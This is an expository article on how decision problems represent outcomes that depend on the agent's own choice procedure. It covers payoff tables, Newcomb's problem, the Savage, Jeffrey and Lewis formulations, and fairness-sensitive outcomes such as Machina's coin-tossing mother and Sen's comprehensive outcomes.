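# How decision problems represent outcomes that depend on the agent's own choice procedure

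## What a payoff table fixes before anyone chooses

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure of the result of its choice. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Decision theorists usually write a choice as a table, with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way the world might be, and the result in the cell where the two meet. Game theory, which deals with several agents choosing at once, uses similar tables.

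A payoff table gives the same result whoever is choosing and however they choose. This doesn't matter for most choices, but in some problems the agent's reward also depends on how it chooses, or on what someone else has worked out about how it chooses, and the table has no obvious place for this. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have extended the table in different ways, and they disagree about what a rational agent should do in some of the resulting problems. Much of the argument has been about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes of money.

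### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone about to go for a long walk who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walker can take the umbrella or leave it at home, and these two options are called acts. The table also lists two states, rain and no rain, which are ways the world might be that the walker does not choose. An outcome is what results from an act in a state, described in as much detail as the walker cares about.

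| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (5) | dry but encumbered (5) |
| Leave it at home | wet (0) | dry and free (10) |

The numbers after the outcomes are utilities. A utility measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome to the others, and it need not stand for money, pleasure or anything selfish. If o(a, s) is the outcome of act a in state s, the expected utility of the act is the average of the utilities in its row, with each one weighted by the probability of its column:

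EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(o(a, s))

The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, so this walker should take the umbrella.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with a 1944 book, tied utilities such as 0, 5 and 10 to choices between gambles. Suppose getting wet has a utility of 0 and walking dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10. If a walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and tossing a fair coin between those two outcomes, carrying it has a utility of 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out their theorem that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions, some utility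 function represents the agent as maximising expected utility, and only that function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

The utilities represent more than an order of preference. If they are changed to 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for dry and free, the order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. This second walker dislikes carrying the umbrella more than the first, and would leave it behind for any chance above one in three of staying dry and free. Here the chance is 0.4.

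### How a whole plan becomes one row

Choices seldom come singly. The walker may hear a forecast first and decide afterwards, which looks like a sequence of events that a table cannot hold. The usual remedy is to let the rows be plans. A policy is a rule that gives an act (or probabilities over acts) for every situation the agent might observe. With two possible forecasts and two acts there are four policies that leave nothing to chance, and each gets a row. The columns have to say what the forecast was as well as what the weather did. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains:

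| | Rain forecast, rain (0.48) | Rain forecast, no rain (0.08) | Dry forecast, rain (0.12) | Dry forecast, no rain (0.32) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it whatever the forecast | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take it only on a rain forecast | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Take it only on a dry forecast | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Following the forecast is best, and the walker can work this out before hearing it.

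The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics* (first edition 1954), treats every chain of decisions as a single decision that covers every contingency. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, possibly rotten, into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If the cook also wonders what to do about breakfast if the omelet is ruined, Savage splits the row "break into bowl" into several, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". He called this approach preposterous if carried to extremes, and said that even a picnic or a game of chess is too much to plan so thoroughly. He thought people have to apply it to small, isolated problems, but he could give no sharp rule for isolating them.

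Game theorists do the same with several players. A strategy is one player's complete plan for the game, and the table of payoffs is called the normal form. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* defines the normal form by three ingredients: a list of players, a set of strategies for each, and a function that gives each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. A table with two rows and two columns describes the entire game, with both suspects' prison terms in each cell. If both confess, each serves five years. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. If neither confesses, each serves one year.

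For each suspect, the other's plan serves as the state. So in a problem with only one agent, the normal form is just the table of acts and states. The lecture notes *Modelling Rational Agents* use the same story to show why the outcomes need enough detail. A cell that gives only the suspect's own prison sentence is enough if the suspect is selfish, but not if the suspect also cares what happens to the partner.

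### Three assumptions in the outcome function

The function o(a, s) takes an act and a state and nothing else. Anyone who writes a problem in this form has therefore assumed three things:

1. Each cell has one fixed outcome.
2. The states do not depend on the act.
3. The cell does not mention how or why the agent chose the act.

Two books gave the payoff table its modern form. One is von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, whose first chapter, *Formulation of the Economic Problem*, traces the theory back to a paper von Neumann published in 1928. The other is by Savage, and the philosopher Johanna Thoma dates the use of state-outcome tables as the standard description of a decision problem to him.

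Each cell has one outcome because Savage defined an act as a function that assigns exactly one consequence to each state. Savage recognized that the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, and he handled this by adding states. There are then four, one for each combination of a good or rotten egg with a yes or no answer to whether a rotten egg spoils the omelet. The economist Edi Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, gets the same result by starting from actions and consequences and defining a state as a list that pairs every action with one consequence. But nobody ever observes a whole state. For example, a patient who has surgery at one hospital cannot find out how the same surgery would have gone at another.

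Some philosophers doubt that a fixed outcome always exists. If an agent turns down a bet on a coin and nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. The entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a solution by David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and Jordan Howard Sobel, who put probabilities of outcomes in each cell where Savage puts a single outcome. The change is modest because the probabilities still depend only on the act and the state.

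The independence of states from acts is less visible in the notation, but the expected utility formula relies on it by using the same P(s) for every row. *Modelling Rational Agents* states the rule that the choice of act should not affect which state obtains. In its example, a student draws up a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass" and concludes that studying is a waste of time, because an evening without study is more fun in either column. The mistake is in the choice of columns, since studying affects whether the student passes.

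In Savage's theory, the requirement comes from an axiom based on what he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate was going to win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat was, so he buys without waiting to find out. His reasoning is good as long as the purchase has no bearing on the election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory states more generally that the principle is reasonable only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that whoever draws up the table must ensure this beforehand. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles are simpler in this respect because each gamble's description includes its odds, which are the same for everyone who takes it.

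A payoff table does not record how the agent reached its choice. Savage wrote that if two acts had the same consequences in every state, there would be "no point in considering them different acts at all". Acts that come from an hour's reflection, habit or a coin toss therefore share a row, provided their consequences match. A game's payoff function likewise takes only the players' strategies as inputs. *Objects of Choice*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2020), gives an artificial but clear example of what this leaves out. Someone will be rewarded for closing their eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally, so the row "close your eyes" has no correct entry. An agent who doesn't want to close its eyes will also think that, if they do close, it will probably be by accident. This makes the row look attractive, even though the agent cannot choose to close its eyes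 by accident.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both.

Some time earlier, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. Whichever act the agent chooses, the probability that the forecast was right is 99%. (The figure varies between versions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia uses 90%.) The agent knows all of this, but does not know what the forecast was. Nothing the agent does now will change the amount in the closed box.

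| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoff table for Newcomb's problem looks like an ordinary one. Each cell contains one fixed sum, and no cell needs to mention how the agent chose, because any two agents who take the same boxes after the same prediction receive the same amount.

The problem lies in the assumption that the states do not depend on the act, because "depend" can mean causal or probabilistic dependence, and the two usually go together. Here the states are causally independent of the act, since the forecast is in the past and the boxes are already full or empty. But they depend on it probabilistically. The probability of the column "predicted one box" is 0.99 given that the agent takes one box, and 0.01 given that the agent takes both. The walker could write 0.6 above the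 rain column and use it for both rows. In this table, if the probabilities should be adjusted to the act at all, each row needs a different figure.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one in each column of the payoff table. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes, so it recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box because it treats the act as evidence about which column the agent is in. Functional decision theory also recommends one box, because it evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's decision function and the forecast depends on that function too. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

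The claim that the table can leave out how the agent chooses is also odd. It is true of each cell taken alone, but which column the agent is in depends on the choice procedure. A predictor who is right 99% of the time presumably knows a good deal about how this agent makes decisions, and used that knowledge to make the prediction that determines the column.

### What else an outcome can depend on

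A forecast is not the only thing that causes trouble of this kind. Besides the act and an independent state of the world, an outcome may depend on:

- a prediction of the act, as when Newcomb's predictor fills the closed box or leaves it empty;
- other people's beliefs, as when a small tip embarrasses the diner only because the waiter was expecting a large one;
- acts in other situations, as when a shopkeeper who would refuse to pay blackmail never receives a threat, and so never has occasion to refuse;
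- the cost of computing, as when a chess player finds the winning move just after running out of time;
- the algorithm itself, as when a contest pays any program that goes through its options in alphabetical order, and pays nothing to a program that picks the same option by another method.

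## Whether the states may depend on the act

One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state. According to the dominance principle, an agent should never choose a dominated act. The principle is attractive because the agent can apply it without knowing any probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking only one, since it pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was.

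The student who decided that studying was a waste of time was also relying on dominance. Schwarz puts numbers on this case in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Each cell below gives the outcome's utility, followed in brackets by the probability of that column's state if the student chooses that row.

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | pass without fun: 1 (0.9) | fail without fun: −8 (0.1) |
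| Don't study | pass with fun: 5 (0.2) | fail with fun: −2 (0.8) |

Not studying has the higher utility in both columns. But a student who studies will probably pass and a student who doesn't will probably fail, so the main comparison is between passing without fun (1) and failing with fun (−2). Weighting each utility by its probability gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

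Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) starts from the rule that an agent may rely on dominance only if it can find a decision table in which the probabilities of the columns do not depend on the act and one act dominates. Applying this rule to Newcomb's problem is not straightforward, because there are two ways to draw the table.

### Two tables for Newcomb's problem

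The usual table has a column for each forecast the predictor might have made. Call it the prediction table. The columns can also record whether the forecast was right, which gives an accuracy table:

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates here. Taking one box is better by $999,000 if the predictor is right, and taking two is better by $1,001,000 if the predictor is wrong.

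Both tables fit the story because any two of the three facts (what the agent did, what the predictor forecast, and whether the forecast was right) determine the third. If the agent takes both boxes and the predictor was right, the predictor must have forecast two boxes, and the agent gets $1,000. The top row is the same in both tables, and the bottom row has the same two sums in the opposite order.

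But the tables lead to different choices. The predictor has a 99% probability of being right whichever act the agent chooses, so the columns of the accuracy table have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 in both rows. Taking one box then has a much higher expected payoff. In the prediction table, taking both boxes dominates, so the agent seems not to need probabilities.

Each table also breaks a rule that the other keeps. The columns of the prediction table are causally but not probabilistically independent of the act, and with the accuracy table it is the other way round. If the predictor has forecast one box, an agent who takes both boxes makes the predictor wrong, and would have made the predictor right by taking one. (Only a predictor with an accuracy of 50% would give both tables columns that are probabilistically independent of the act. The tables would then agree that two boxes is better,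 by $501,000 to $500,000.)

Nozick's 1969 paper presented the problem as a conflict between two principles that decision theorists had both accepted. The agent should take both boxes according to the dominance principle, but only one according to the principle of maximising expected utility, with the probability of each forecast conditional on the act. The student's case had already shown that an agent can't always trust dominance, and Schmidtz and Wright credit Nozick with noticing that the same is true of expected utility.

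Nozick's example was a career choice, which Schmidtz and Wright retell with names. Joe's father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a liking for academic life, and Tom did not have it. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but if he chooses athletics, it is less likely that Stu was his father and that he will get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to become an athlete for this reason, because nothing Joe does now can change who his father is. Joe's choice is evidence about which column he is in, but unlike the student's choice, it does not influence the column, and Nozick thought influence was what mattered.

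The prisoner's dilemma can also be written as two different tables. Confessing dominates when the columns are "partner confesses" and "partner stays silent", but not when they are "partner does the same as me" and "partner does the opposite". In the second table, a suspect who stays silent gets one year in prison if the partner does the same and eight if the partner does the opposite, while a suspect who confesses gets five years and none, respectively. A suspect who expects the partner to think alike will assign most of the probability to "the same" and will find silence attractive.

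### Savage: only independent states

The oldest remedy is to rule out tables like the student's. The formula stays as it was,

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(o(a, s)),

but whoever draws the table must choose columns that do not depend on the act. The student can do this with columns that say how the result depends on studying. Suppose studying never causes anyone to fail. Then there are three possibilities, and the probabilities follow from the ones above:

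| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only by studying (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Not studying no longer dominates, because it is worse in the middle column. The expected utilities are again 0.1 and −0.6.

The student has to do some causal thinking before the formula is useful, and has to assign probabilities to columns that, like Karni's states, nobody can fully observe.

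A more serious difficulty is that "independent" has several meanings. Schwarz's textbook distinguishes three:

- A state is logically independent of an act if every combination of the two, done or not done and true or false, is possible.
- It is probabilistically independent if learning that the agent does the act would leave its probability unchanged.
- It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether it obtains.

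Logical independence is too weak a requirement, since the student's original columns already meet it. Those columns are neither probabilistically nor causally independent of the acts, so the student's case gives no reason to prefer one of these two requirements over the other. The choice between them determines what the agent should do in Newcomb's problem. If the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts, the agent should use the accuracy table and take one box. If they must be causally independent, the agent should use the prediction table and take both.

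Schwarz describes evidential and causal decision theory as two readings of the same formula that differ only in the kind of independence they require. Each camp accuses the other of making the student's mistake. Savage's remedy therefore does not settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

### Jeffrey: probabilities conditional on the act

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement of independence in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In his framework acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. "The agent takes one box", "the predictor forecast one box" and "the agent gets $1,000,000" are the same kind of thing, and the agent can have a probability and a desirability for each. The desirability of an act A is

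V(A) = Σₛ P(S | A) · V(A & S),

where P(S | A), the probability of S given A, is P(S & A) divided by P(A). The number above a column is replaced by a separate number in each cell, as in the table with the student's probabilities. For Newcomb's problem the numbers are:

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Take two boxes | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With this formula, the choice of columns doesn't affect the result, as long as an act and a column together determine everything the agent cares about. For an agent who takes both boxes, "the predictor was right" and "the predictor forecast two boxes" are the same event, so they have the same probability and the same payoff. Both tables for Newcomb's problem now favour taking one box, and the student can keep the columns "will pass" and "won't pass".

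The formula also requires agents to have probabilities for their own acts, because P(A) is in the denominator, and it is undefined for an act whose probability is zero. Savage's formula does not require these probabilities.

The phrase "right 99% of the time" is also ambiguous. As Schmidtz and Wright note, the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that it could naturally mean that 99% of forecasts come true, which is a different probability from the one in Jeffrey's formula. Suppose 1,000 people play, and 90% of forecasts of each kind come true. The predictor forecasts one box for 10 people, of whom 9 take one box. It forecasts two boxes for the other 990, of whom 99 take one box. Then 108 people take one box, and only 9 of them, about 8%, find the million. The usual version of the problem avoids the ambiguity by stipulating the probability of the forecast given the act.

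The main objection to Jeffrey's formula is that it treats evidence and influence alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, but the first toss does not affect the second. Conditional probabilities measure how strongly one thing is evidence for another, and an act can be strong evidence for things it does not change. By Jeffrey's formula, Joe should become an athlete if he minds the disease enough.

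People who favour one box see this as an advantage because probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while philosophers still disagree about what causation is. Schwarz cites Bertrand Russell, who wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy.

### Lewis: states about what the act would cause

David Lewis argued in *Causal decision theory* (1981) that cases like Newcomb's problem show that a theory of rational choice needs causal distinctions. He put them into the states. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the agent's present acts would, and would not, affect the things it cares about. If K stands for a dependency hypothesis, the expected utility of an act A is

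U(A) = Σₖ P(K) · U(A & K).

P(K) is not conditional on the act. The agent may regard its act as evidence about which hypothesis is true, but the formula does not use this evidence.

The student's three columns, from "passes either way" to "fails either way", are simple dependency hypotheses. Newcomb's problem has two, since the closed box is either full or empty. If it is full, the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking only that box and $1,001,000 by taking both. If it is empty, the agent would get nothing by taking only that box and $1,000 by taking both. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) and taking one is worth 1,000,000p. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

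In practice nobody writes out a complete dependency hypothesis, and ordinary states often serve the same purpose. The philosopher J. Dimitri Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Lewis called a set of states rich if, once the act and the state are given, adding the dependency hypothesis makes no difference to how good the result is. The columns of the prediction table are rich in this sense. So are "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", but they fail a second requirement, that the act not influence which state obtains.

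Causal decision theorists often use sentences about what would happen to say when there is no such influence. Dorst reports in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that Allan Gibbard and William Harper counted a state as causally independent of a choice between two acts if it would obtain after the first act exactly when it would obtain after the second. They were developing Robert Stalnaker's suggestion, made in a 1972 letter to Lewis, to replace P(S | A) with the probability of the sentence "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". In Newcomb's problem, this is the probability of the forecast, whichever act A is.

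Such sentences cause trouble when the result is a matter of chance, as with the coin that nobody tossed. Brian Skyrms therefore separated the factors outside the agent's influence, K, from those it may influence, C:

U(A) = Σₖ P(K) · Σ꜀ P(C | K & A) · U(C & K & A).

The inner sum uses conditional probabilities again, but only after K has fixed everything the agent cannot affect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions of causal decision theory agree wherever their background assumptions hold. They also differ from Jeffrey's theory in the same way. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), an evidential agent maximises E(U | A = a), the utility it expects given that it does a, whereas a causal agent maximises E(U(a)), the utility it expects doing a to bring about.

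Dependency hypotheses are especially useful when the agent does not know what causes what. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no effect on the closed box, and would take one if they could not rule out an effect. By Lewis's formula, even a small doubt is enough to favor taking one box. The agent might give probability q to a third hypothesis, on which the closed box somehow fills if the agent takes one box and empties if the agent takes both. Taking one box is better by $999,000 under this hypothesis and worse by $1,000 under the other two, so it has the higher expected value whenever q is more than one in a thousand. Some people who take one box may not believe that the contents are fixed.

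Lewis's formula is only as reliable as the agent's causal beliefs, and it relies on a causal notion that Jeffrey did not need. *Subjective Causality* (2024) partly addresses this concern. It proves that if an agent's preferences between interventions (acts that set some feature of the world to a chosen value) satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility in some causal model. A further axiom makes the model unique, so an observer could infer the agent's causal beliefs from its preferences, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred utilities. The paper leaves open how such models relate to Lewis's hypotheses.

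*Cheating Death in Damascus* calls Lewis's hypotheses "systematically impoverished" because they omit the ways a forecast depends on the agent's decision function. It proposes functional decision theory, which includes them. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend taking both boxes without relying on causal dominance. They argue that the causal dominance principle has counterexamples even when the act has no influence on the states.

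### Does the story describe two different games?

The physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford think that all this effort goes into a question that nobody has properly asked. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that people who take one box and people who take both are playing different games, and that each side is right about its own. (Benford had worked with Newcomb, who told him he would take only the closed box.)

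They call the person who takes one box Fearful and the person who takes both Realist. Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's guess. There are two ways to break up the joint probability of y and g, and Wolpert and Benford assign one to each player:

- Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y). The predictor sets P(g | y), which is its accuracy, and the agent sets P(y), the probability of taking one box or two. If the accuracy is high, the agent does best by taking one box for certain.
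- Realist: P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g). The predictor sets P(g). The agent sets P(y | g), and can make it the same whatever the guess was. Choice and guess are then independent, and the agent does best by taking both boxes.

Fearful's and Realist's assumptions are compatible only if the agent is certain to take one particular option. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about each act, as Fearful assumes, and the agent decides by tossing a fair coin. Then when the predictor has guessed one box, the agent takes one box 99% of the time. Realist assumed that the agent could make this figure 50%.

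In the longer version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), Wolpert and Benford call such a game "over-played" because the players' strategies together break the laws of probability. The same conflict arises at almost any accuracy, so they consider the predictor's near-perfect record irrelevant. Their argument also holds if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the predictor watches the agent choose. Realist would then be assuming that the agent can hide its choice completely, which sounds much less plausible than the claim that the past is fixed.

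The statistician Radford Neal disagrees in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He makes it a condition of the problem that the predictor is equally likely to be right about people who take one box and people who take both. Realist's game violates this condition, since a guess that is independent of the choice shows no skill at predicting it. But an agent can accept the condition and still take both boxes, because the guess can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally. Neal quotes Lewis, who insists on using the unconditional probabilities of the dependency hypotheses.

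Neal's reply is easiest to see with one set of beliefs. Take an agent who is undecided and gives each act a probability of 50%, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Take two boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Jeffrey's formula uses the proportions within each row, 99 to 1 in favour of a correct forecast, so an agent who follows it takes one box. Lewis's formula uses the column totals, 0.5 and 0.5, for both rows, so an agent who follows it takes both boxes. The two agents agree about every probability in the table but disagree about which ones to use in evaluating an act, so describing the game more carefully would not end their dispute.

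Fearful's game does not fit the story very well either. Wolpert and Benford say in a footnote that turning it into an ordinary game would require the agent to move first and the predictor second, the reverse of the order Newcomb described. Their argument that there are only two games depends on there being only two variables. A third variable, such as the agent's character before the forecast, could influence both the guess and the choice, just as Stu's gene would influence both Joe's health and his taste in careers. The guess and the choice would then be correlated even though neither affects the other.

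Wolpert and Benford are right that the agent cannot change its probability of taking one box without also changing the predictor's accuracy or the probability of each forecast. As the undecided agent becomes more confident that it will take both boxes, its probability that the closed box is full falls from 50% towards 1%. But by Lewis's formula, taking both boxes remains $1,000 better throughout, so the agent has no reason to change its mind.

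## Describing outcomes so that they include how the choice was made

The remedies in the dispute over states change the table's columns or their probabilities. If an agent also cares about how it chooses, the cells need to change too. The simplest way is to include how the agent chose in the description of each outcome.

### A mother, two children and a coin

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Mark Machina (1989) describes a mother who has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, and she would much rather give it to either than to neither. But she would rather toss a fair coin to decide who gets it than give it directly to Abigail or to Benjamin.

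| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail gets it | Abigail gets it |
| Give it to Benjamin | Benjamin gets it | Benjamin gets it |
| Toss for it | Abigail gets it | Benjamin gets it |

No utilities for these outcomes can represent her preference for the toss. The expected utility of the toss is ½ × U(Abigail gets it) + ½ × U(Benjamin gets it), and the average of two numbers cannot be greater than both. Since she is indifferent between the children, the two utilities are equal. If each is 10, the expected utility of the toss is also 10.

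The preference breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, the independence axiom. The axiom implies that if an agent is indifferent between two prizes, swapping one for the other in a gamble leaves the gamble just as good. But if the mother swaps "Benjamin gets it" for "Abigail gets it" on tails, Abigail is certain to get the treat, which the mother likes less than the original toss. According to *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with the axiom.

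The economist Peter Diamond had made the same point in a comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). He was replying to John Harsanyi, who had argued in 1955 that society should maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both obey expected utility theory and society respects preferences that everyone shares. Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to society because it leaves no room for giving each person a "fair shake". Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his objection with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think a lottery between the patients is better than just picking one.

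The mother's preference stops being a problem if the outcomes include the procedure:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail gets it outright (10) | Abigail gets it outright (10) |
| Give it to Benjamin | Benjamin gets it outright (10) | Benjamin gets it outright (10) |
| Toss for it | Abigail gets it by a fair toss (11) | Benjamin gets it by a fair toss (11) |

The toss now has expected utility 11 and the other two acts have 10, by the same formula as before. The mother also no longer violates the independence axiom. "Benjamin gets it by a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it outright" are not equally good, so the axiom does not require her to be indifferent to the swap.

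The new utilities also affect other choices. Suppose the mother comes to favour Abigail, so that Abigail getting the treat outright is worth 10 + d, and a fair toss still adds 1 to either child's outcome. The toss is then worth 11 + d/2, which is more than 10 + d if d is less than 2. She should therefore keep tossing unless her favouritism reaches that threshold.

### How much of the procedure to include

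In Machina's story, Abigail wins the coin toss. Benjamin objects that his mother said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. She answers that he has had his chance. If the outcomes are only "who gets the treat", she seems to face the same choice as before the toss, and Benjamin's argument looks sound. But it would look just as sound after every later toss, and if she kept following it, she would never give anyone the treat.

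Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* why a plan that allows a second toss can be unfair even though each toss is fair. If the mother tosses again after heads but not after tails, Abigail needs two heads in a row, so her chance is a quarter and Benjamin's is three quarters. "After a coin toss" is therefore too vague a description, and the outcome has to include the chances that the whole plan gave each child. The order of events also matters, because if the mother sees how the coin has landed before she decides which side stands for which child, the coin gives neither child a chance. She therefore has a reason to avoid looking at it early.

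Bradley and Stefánsson also describe a harder case, in which a planner can give a good to one person or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it. Whoever wins the toss would benefit slightly less than the first person would have. A planner who cares enough about spreading chances will toss anyway, which violates dominance if the outcomes specify only who gets how much. Once the coin has landed, the planner seems to have a reason to give the good to the first person instead. They reply that the other two benefited from having a chance, and that abandoning the plan would destroy that benefit.

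The formula in *Fairness and risk attitudes* makes room for such benefits. If a lottery P gives outcome zⱼ the probability Pⱼ, its value is

Σⱼ Pⱼ · V(zⱼ, P),

where the value V of an outcome can depend on the lottery it came from. In the mother's case, V is 11 for either child getting the treat by a fair toss. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that the extra value arises because chances are themselves goods with diminishing returns, so that half a chance of a kidney is worth more than half a kidney's value to a patient. If it is worth 0.6 of the kidney to each patient, the lottery gives them 1.2 between them, compared with 1 if one patient gets the kidney outright.

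Reweighting the probabilities would not have the same effect. In rank-dependent utility theory, an alternative to expected utility theory, a cautious agent might give a half chance of a good a weight of only (½)², or a quarter. The lottery would then be worth half a kidney to the two patients together. But when the planner applies the theory to the choice as a whole, the theory still requires indifference between acts whose outcomes are equally good in every state. The planner therefore has to describe the outcomes in more detail or give up that requirement.

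### Sen's comprehensive outcomes

The economist Amartya Sen provided general terms for this kind of redescription. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who chooses. He calls the end result by itself, such as Abigail having the treat, a culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it.

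In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted on that chair, but would not rush to take it. Both ways of getting the chair lead to the same culmination outcome, the guest sitting in it, but the comprehensive outcomes differ because in one the guest has grabbed the best seat.

Choices can also depend on the menu, the set of options available to the agent. In an example from Sen's earlier paper *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), someone at dinner is offered a fruit basket with one apple left and politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. No ranking of "this apple", "that apple" and "nothing" accounts for both choices, because if "this apple" ranks above "nothing" when there are two apples, it should still do so when the other apple is gone.

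With comprehensive outcomes, the diner can rank taking one of two apples first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third. The diner isn't confused about apples, and just doesn't want to be the person who takes the last one. (If the concern is with what the other guests expect, their beliefs have to enter the game too, which takes more than a longer description of the meal.)

### Can redescription excuse anything?

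One worry is that if we can define a new outcome for every odd choice, any behaviour counts as consistent and expected utility theory rules nothing out. Someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea seems to have circular preferences. But if "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was cocoa" count as different outcomes, the preferences are no longer circular.

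The philosopher John Broome answered this in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* by proposing that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when he can choose only between mountaineering and staying at home, he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and Maurice's preferences are consistent. The tea drinker needs a comparable reason, and the fact that the other drink was cocoa doesn't seem to be one.

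Broome's rule lets the mother keep her preference if it is rational to care about fairness. It also stops the theory from being empty, but only by adding a judgement that the theory's consistency conditions do not provide. Someone who accepts all the mathematics of expected utility but thinks that only who gets the treat matters will refuse to split the outcomes and will still call the mother irrational.

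The worry returns when the outcomes include exact chances. A coin that gives Abigail a 50% chance and one that gives her 51% then have no outcome in common, so any preference between them is consistent with some set of utilities. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that their theory may be too permissive without further constraints. The rule for the mother who favours Abigail constrained her preferences only because of the extra assumption that a fair toss always adds the same amount.

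### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theory has a more technical difficulty with these outcomes. Savage derived an agent's utilities from preferences between acts instead of assuming them. He compared outcomes using constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. For example, the walker prefers being dry to being wet if they prefer an act that leaves them dry whatever the weather to one that leaves them wet whatever the weather.

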